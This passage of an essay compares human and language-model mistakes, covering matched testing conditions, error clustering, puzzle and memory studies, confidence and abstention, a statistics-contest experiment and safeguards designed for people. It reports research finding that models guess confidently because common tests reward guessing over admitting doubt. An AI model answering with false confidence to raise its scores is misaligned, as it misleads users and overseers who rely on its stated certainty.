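The person scores higher in both matched comparisons, but the model at its best looks clearly better than the tired person. The opposite mismatch can be just as misleading. If the rested person scored 92% instead, the model would score higher when both were at their best, but the model working from pieces would trail the rested person by 22.4 points.

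A comparison under working conditions has to give the tired person and the model the same job. It would be unfair to give the model a problem in pieces and the person the whole problem at once, because people can also jump to conclusions before they have heard everything. The conditions should also appear in realistic proportions. If a fifth of the problems come in pieces, and the person is tired only for that fifth, the person averages 94.6% and the model 89.5%. Each side should also have the safeguards it would have in practice. Liu and colleagues added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear request, which raised GPT-5.2's score on maths problems given in pieces to 80.6%. This would shrink the tired person's lead on those problems from 15.4 points to 4.4, but a hospital or firm could widen it again by letting its staff sleep.

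The choice between the two matched comparisons depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model has an ability should compare the model and people at their best, since a poor result in bad conditions proves little about what either can do. Someone deciding whether to replace particular workers should compare both in working conditions. The usual evidence fits neither comparison, because developers mostly test models on complete, tidy instructions, while figures on human error often come from crash records and hospital wards. This mismatch tends to make models look more reliable, relative to people, than they are.

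A minimum standard can deliberately compare a machine's everyday performance with that of an unimpaired person. Britain's draft principles, for example, judge an automated car in everyday use against a sober, attentive driver. This would be an unfair way to find out whether cars or people drive better, but it is a reasonable standard because the law requires the same care from people even on a bad day.

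## Whether AI mistakes are unlike human ones

Matching the conditions allows a fair comparison of how often people and models make mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they go wrong in the same way. Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that they don't. In their account, people make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know. Language models, they say, make mistakes at seemingly random points in every subject, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

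Schneier and Sanders concluded that models need new safeguards because the existing ones suit human mistakes. They conceded that people share some of the models' odd behavior. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers to opinion polls.

Three parts of their claim can be tested separately: where errors occur, what the wrong answers look like, and whether confidence drops when the answer is wrong. They also said that severity does not set AI mistakes apart from human ones, but a 2026 experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

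### Where the errors fall

A model's success on a question is moderately linked to how easy people find it, which would not be so if its errors were scattered at random. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean that they found the tasks hard in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word-puzzle items that more people had solved.

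There are many exceptions in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people got right. The answer was a lantern, but GPT-4o often said it was a torch.

Models agree with one another more closely than they agree with people. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates on 400 visual puzzles. The correlation between people and each model setup was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlations between model setups ran from 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four setups were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which probably raises the correlations between setups. But Studdiford and Lupyan also found that very different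 models made much the same errors on the everyday problems they tested. Models' errors therefore cluster, but often on problems where a person would not expect them, so they look random to that person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, explain one such cluster in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. Some birthdays appear many times in the text a model learns from, some once and some never. A statistical result due to Alan Turing uses the share that appears exactly once to estimate the share that never appears. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a model trained on that text should, before any further training, get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It will know Einstein's birthday but may get the birthday of someone known only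 from one obituary wrong. Users cannot tell which people were rare in the training text, so the errors seem random.

Other errors follow from how models receive text. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it gave 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Models receive words in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length, spelled the word out and counted one D.

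The amount of training text may also explain which languages models handle best. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six mostly older models formed the plurals of invented words. The models did better in English and Spanish than in Greek and Catalan, and the researchers concluded that the number of speakers mattered more than the grammar. The evidence is thin, because ranking the languages by number of speakers or by grammatical complexity changes only whether Greek or Catalan comes last.

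### What the wrong answers look like

LeGris and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. Their puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Because solvers draw the whole grid instead of choosing from a list, they can be wrong in many ways, and a wrong grid gives clues about the rule the solver used.

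The researchers worked backwards from each wrong grid:

1. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They showed a language model this program and the wrong grid, and had it propose changes to a few lines.
3. They ran each changed program on the puzzle.
4. They kept the program only if it drew the same wrong grid, allowing for one or two stray cells in larger grids.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. That rule works for the first two examples and fails on the third.

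The method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts by nearly 1,400 people. Most of these attempts made some sense, since a program only a few lines away from the correct one would produce them. The programs were also simpler than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues ran it on correct answers as a control. Programs that matched people's errors were 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% for the controls. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted only some of the examples, so people seem to stop looking once they have a rule that is good enough.

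The models did much the same. The table covers the puzzles that both people and models attempted.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points |
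| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points |

(The people's figures for reproduced attempts and shortening include later attempts. The models' shortening figures come from only 56 puzzles, so they are best compared with one another.)

At lower effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved fewer puzzles and its mistaken rules were simpler. The most common error, for people and for every model setup, was to do the right kind of thing but base it on the wrong feature, such as choosing the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. This accounted for 45% of people's reproduced errors and 64% of Qwen's.

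LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. A classifier's score was how often it would rank a random model error as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. For the same model at high effort and for Qwen, which both solve more puzzles than people do, they were 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing. The weaker models' errors were therefore easier to tell from human ones. Part of the difference may be because the stronger models made fewer errors for the classifiers to learn from.

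Studdiford and Lupyan found that the strongest models resembled people least, which is compatible with the classifier results even though the two seem to conflict. They measured which problems people and models got wrong, whereas the classifiers were applied to the wrong answers themselves. A model can fail on different problems from a person and still make very humanlike mistakes.

The half of errors that the method could not reproduce might include the bizarre mistakes that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. But the method failed on models no more often than on people, which suggests that models are not especially prone to such mistakes. This comparison may be skewed, because a language model proposed the changes to the programs, and it may be better at guessing how another model went wrong than how a person did.

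The study also tested only two models, both open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and its closest comparisons use just 56 puzzles. The most capable models now solve nearly all the puzzles in this set, so their rare errors might differ from the ones studied. LeGris and colleagues removed grids with only one or two wrong cells because these were probably misplaced clicks. That makes sense in a study of reasoning, but it excludes careless slips, the errors one would most expect from a tired person.

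### Forgetting

The difference is clearer in memory. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten classic memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated 20 without a mistake. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks.

To make the models forget, the researchers either reminded them that people have limited memories or made them store everything in four short notes. The resulting mistakes did not look human. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the reminder. Those models often repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, while models working from notes often left off the end.

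People's errors also came in runs, which fits Schneier and Sanders's remark that human mistakes cluster, but the errors of models working from notes clustered even more. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for those models and 56% for the reminded models.

These error patterns are weak evidence about how models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to act forgetful. A model following that instruction is imitating a person, and may do it badly. The near-perfect scores are the stronger result, but they came from fairly short material, and models do lose track in long texts and muddled conversations.

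*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compared a deliberately disrupted language model with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. On the hardest items in a naming test, the patients' most common error was usually a made-up word, while the model typically gave no answer or a related word. On the easiest items, most errors by both the patients and the model were failures to answer.

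### Confidence and declining to answer

The claim that models are equally confident whether right or wrong can mean that a model has no internal signal of doubt, or that it has one but its answers do not reflect it.

At least some models have an internal confidence signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline. Low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In one model, Gemma 3, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model declined less often when they raised it and more often when they lowered it.

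That is good evidence that these models can tell when they are guessing. But Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged declining, with a false warning that some questions had no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1, because it declined only 4% of the time. Their result therefore applies only to models that decline more readily, under instructions that encourage it.

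Kalai and colleagues argue that models usually guess because developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt and the tenth gave only partial credit. They point out that students bluff in exams for the same reason.

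They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper says 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking it would expect to gain 0.6.

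Telling a model how sure it must be before answering has worked poorly so far. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions it declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

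Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and others, four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored less than if they had declined every question. Under this kind of scoring, that can happen only if their answers were right less often than the threshold required. Moon also notes that in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. It should have answered them all, because anyone picking the most likely of four options should be at least 25% sure.

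On this evidence, Schneier and Sanders were wrong about the internal signal but largely right about what users see. They may overestimate how well people judge their own performance, though, since tired people also tend to underestimate how badly they are doing.

### How large the errors are

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues compared a model with experts on a task where the size of an error can be measured. They reused a 2016 contest in which each team of statisticians wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets. The program had to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. The organisers had generated the outcomes by computer, so they knew the true effects.

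Perrett and colleagues gave the contest instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 programs independently. Three did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five were badly wrong, with typical errors ranging from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome, where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The human teams' entries differed very little from one another.

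An average error of 219 billion suggests a program that was wrong about everything, but the published figures point to something else. They include the root mean squared error, which squares the errors before averaging, and the bias, which is the plain average. If a program is off by *X* on a single dataset and right on all the others, then

root mean squared error = X / √7,700

bias = X / 7,700

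and the bias is about 1.1% of the root mean squared error. For the worst program it was 1.2%. That is roughly what one absurd result among 7,700 would produce, although positive and negative errors in many datasets could cancel out and give the same ratio. The program's stated margins of error also contained the true effect almost as often as they should have.

By the same reasoning, the program with a typical error of only 3 standard deviations was wrong nearly everywhere, because its bias was almost as large as its root mean squared error. This may be the more dangerous failure, because an estimate off by 3 standard deviations could pass for a surprising discovery, while anyone who looked at an estimate in the trillions would reject it.

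The quality of the programs depended heavily on the method the model chose. All eight respectable programs used an existing software package. Most of the poor ones implemented a weighting method from scratch and made mistakes in it. Perrett and colleagues argue that an expert would not be this inconsistent, and that better instructions would only add the expertise of whoever wrote them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The statisticians chose to enter a contest and presumably checked their work before submitting it, whereas the researchers used each of the model's programs as it was first written. The experiment also covers only one model and one task, and newer models may do better. Still, someone who saw only the eight good programs would think the model was a competent statistician and have no warning of the other twelve.

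### Safeguards built for people

Even if a pharmacy's staff and a language model both misread 1% of prescriptions, they are not necessarily equally safe. The pharmacy already knows a good deal about how its staff make mistakes, so it can shorten their shifts, keep drugs with similar names on different shelves, and have a second person check the dangerous drugs. The table lists some familiar safeguards, several from Schneier and Sanders, and how they would work on a model.

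| Safeguard | Human failing | Effect on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating casino dealers | Attention fades during a long, dull task | Another copy of the model has the same weaknesses, though a new conversation may help |
| Roadside breath test | Alcohol | None, because there is no such state to detect |
| Counting surgical instruments | Forgetting one | Works, whatever caused the mistake |
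| Double-entry bookkeeping | Slips in copying figures | Works unless the model puts the same wrong figure in both places |
| Appeal courts | One judge's misjudgement | Works if the appeal judge goes wrong on different cases |

Breath tests and limits on working hours are aimed at the worker's condition, so they would not reveal that a model is about to fail. Rumble strips that wake drowsy drivers also do little for robotaxis, which seldom run off the road. Counting surgical instruments is a check on the work itself, so it is useful whether a person or a machine left one behind. An organisation that replaces people with a model should therefore check which of its safeguards depend on how people fail.

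Models can also be checked in some ways that people would not tolerate. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This works well when the model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, and comparing them would have revealed the problem. The method works badly when the mistake is consistent. A majority vote over the ten counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" would have returned a wrong number that appeared to have strong support.

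Repetition would also have helped with the contest programs. Of the 17 that ran, 5 were wildly wrong, but the median of the 17 estimates for a dataset would nearly always have fallen within the range of the other 12.

A fault in a widely used model can also cause the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each receive the same unusual prescription on the same day. If every pharmacist independently has a 1% chance of misreading it, about ten patients will get the wrong drug, and more than 20 rarely will. If all the pharmacies instead rely on one program, with a 1% chance of a fault that makes it misread this prescription every time, the expected number is still ten. But the actual number will be either zero or 1,000, and hospitals that could treat ten poisoned patients might not be able to treat 1,000.

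Real models are less uniform than this, since the same instructions led to 20 different programs. Once someone finds a shared fault, it is at least easy to correct everywhere, as with the bail algorithm.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model does little to help, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared mistakes even between two different kinds of AI system that grade work against set criteria. Passing work from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

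### When unlike errors are useful

If a person and a model make mistakes on different cases, each can catch what the other misses, as in the calculation for the doctor and the diagnostic AI. The puzzle results suggest that a person is a better check on a model than another model is, because the models' success rates matched one another much more closely than they matched people's. A model can also help people substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 72.5%, or about 31, of the 43 Dutch items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

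So the difference between human and AI mistakes, which Schneier and Sanders treat mainly as a danger, is also a reason to use people and models together. Both views can be right, because the difference helps only if somebody notices the mistake. People can usually recognise the answer to a word puzzle once someone proposes it, but they may not be able to tell that a factual claim is false. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave a plausible but wrong one, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

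The invented title is a bigger problem than the answer in which cabbages eat goats, because it looks normal. A checker wouldn't expect it, since a human colleague who didn't know the title would probably have said so. The cabbage answer is just as unexpected, but any reader can see that it's absurd. A human checker may also miss mistakes that come from a bias people and models share, as with the stew that stays on the table.

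This complicates Schneier and Sanders's suggestion to train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. If people check the output, this training could remove the errors they catch most easily and leave the ones they overlook. It would be more useful to train models to make mistakes as careful people do, on questions that look hard and with a warning that the answer may be wrong.
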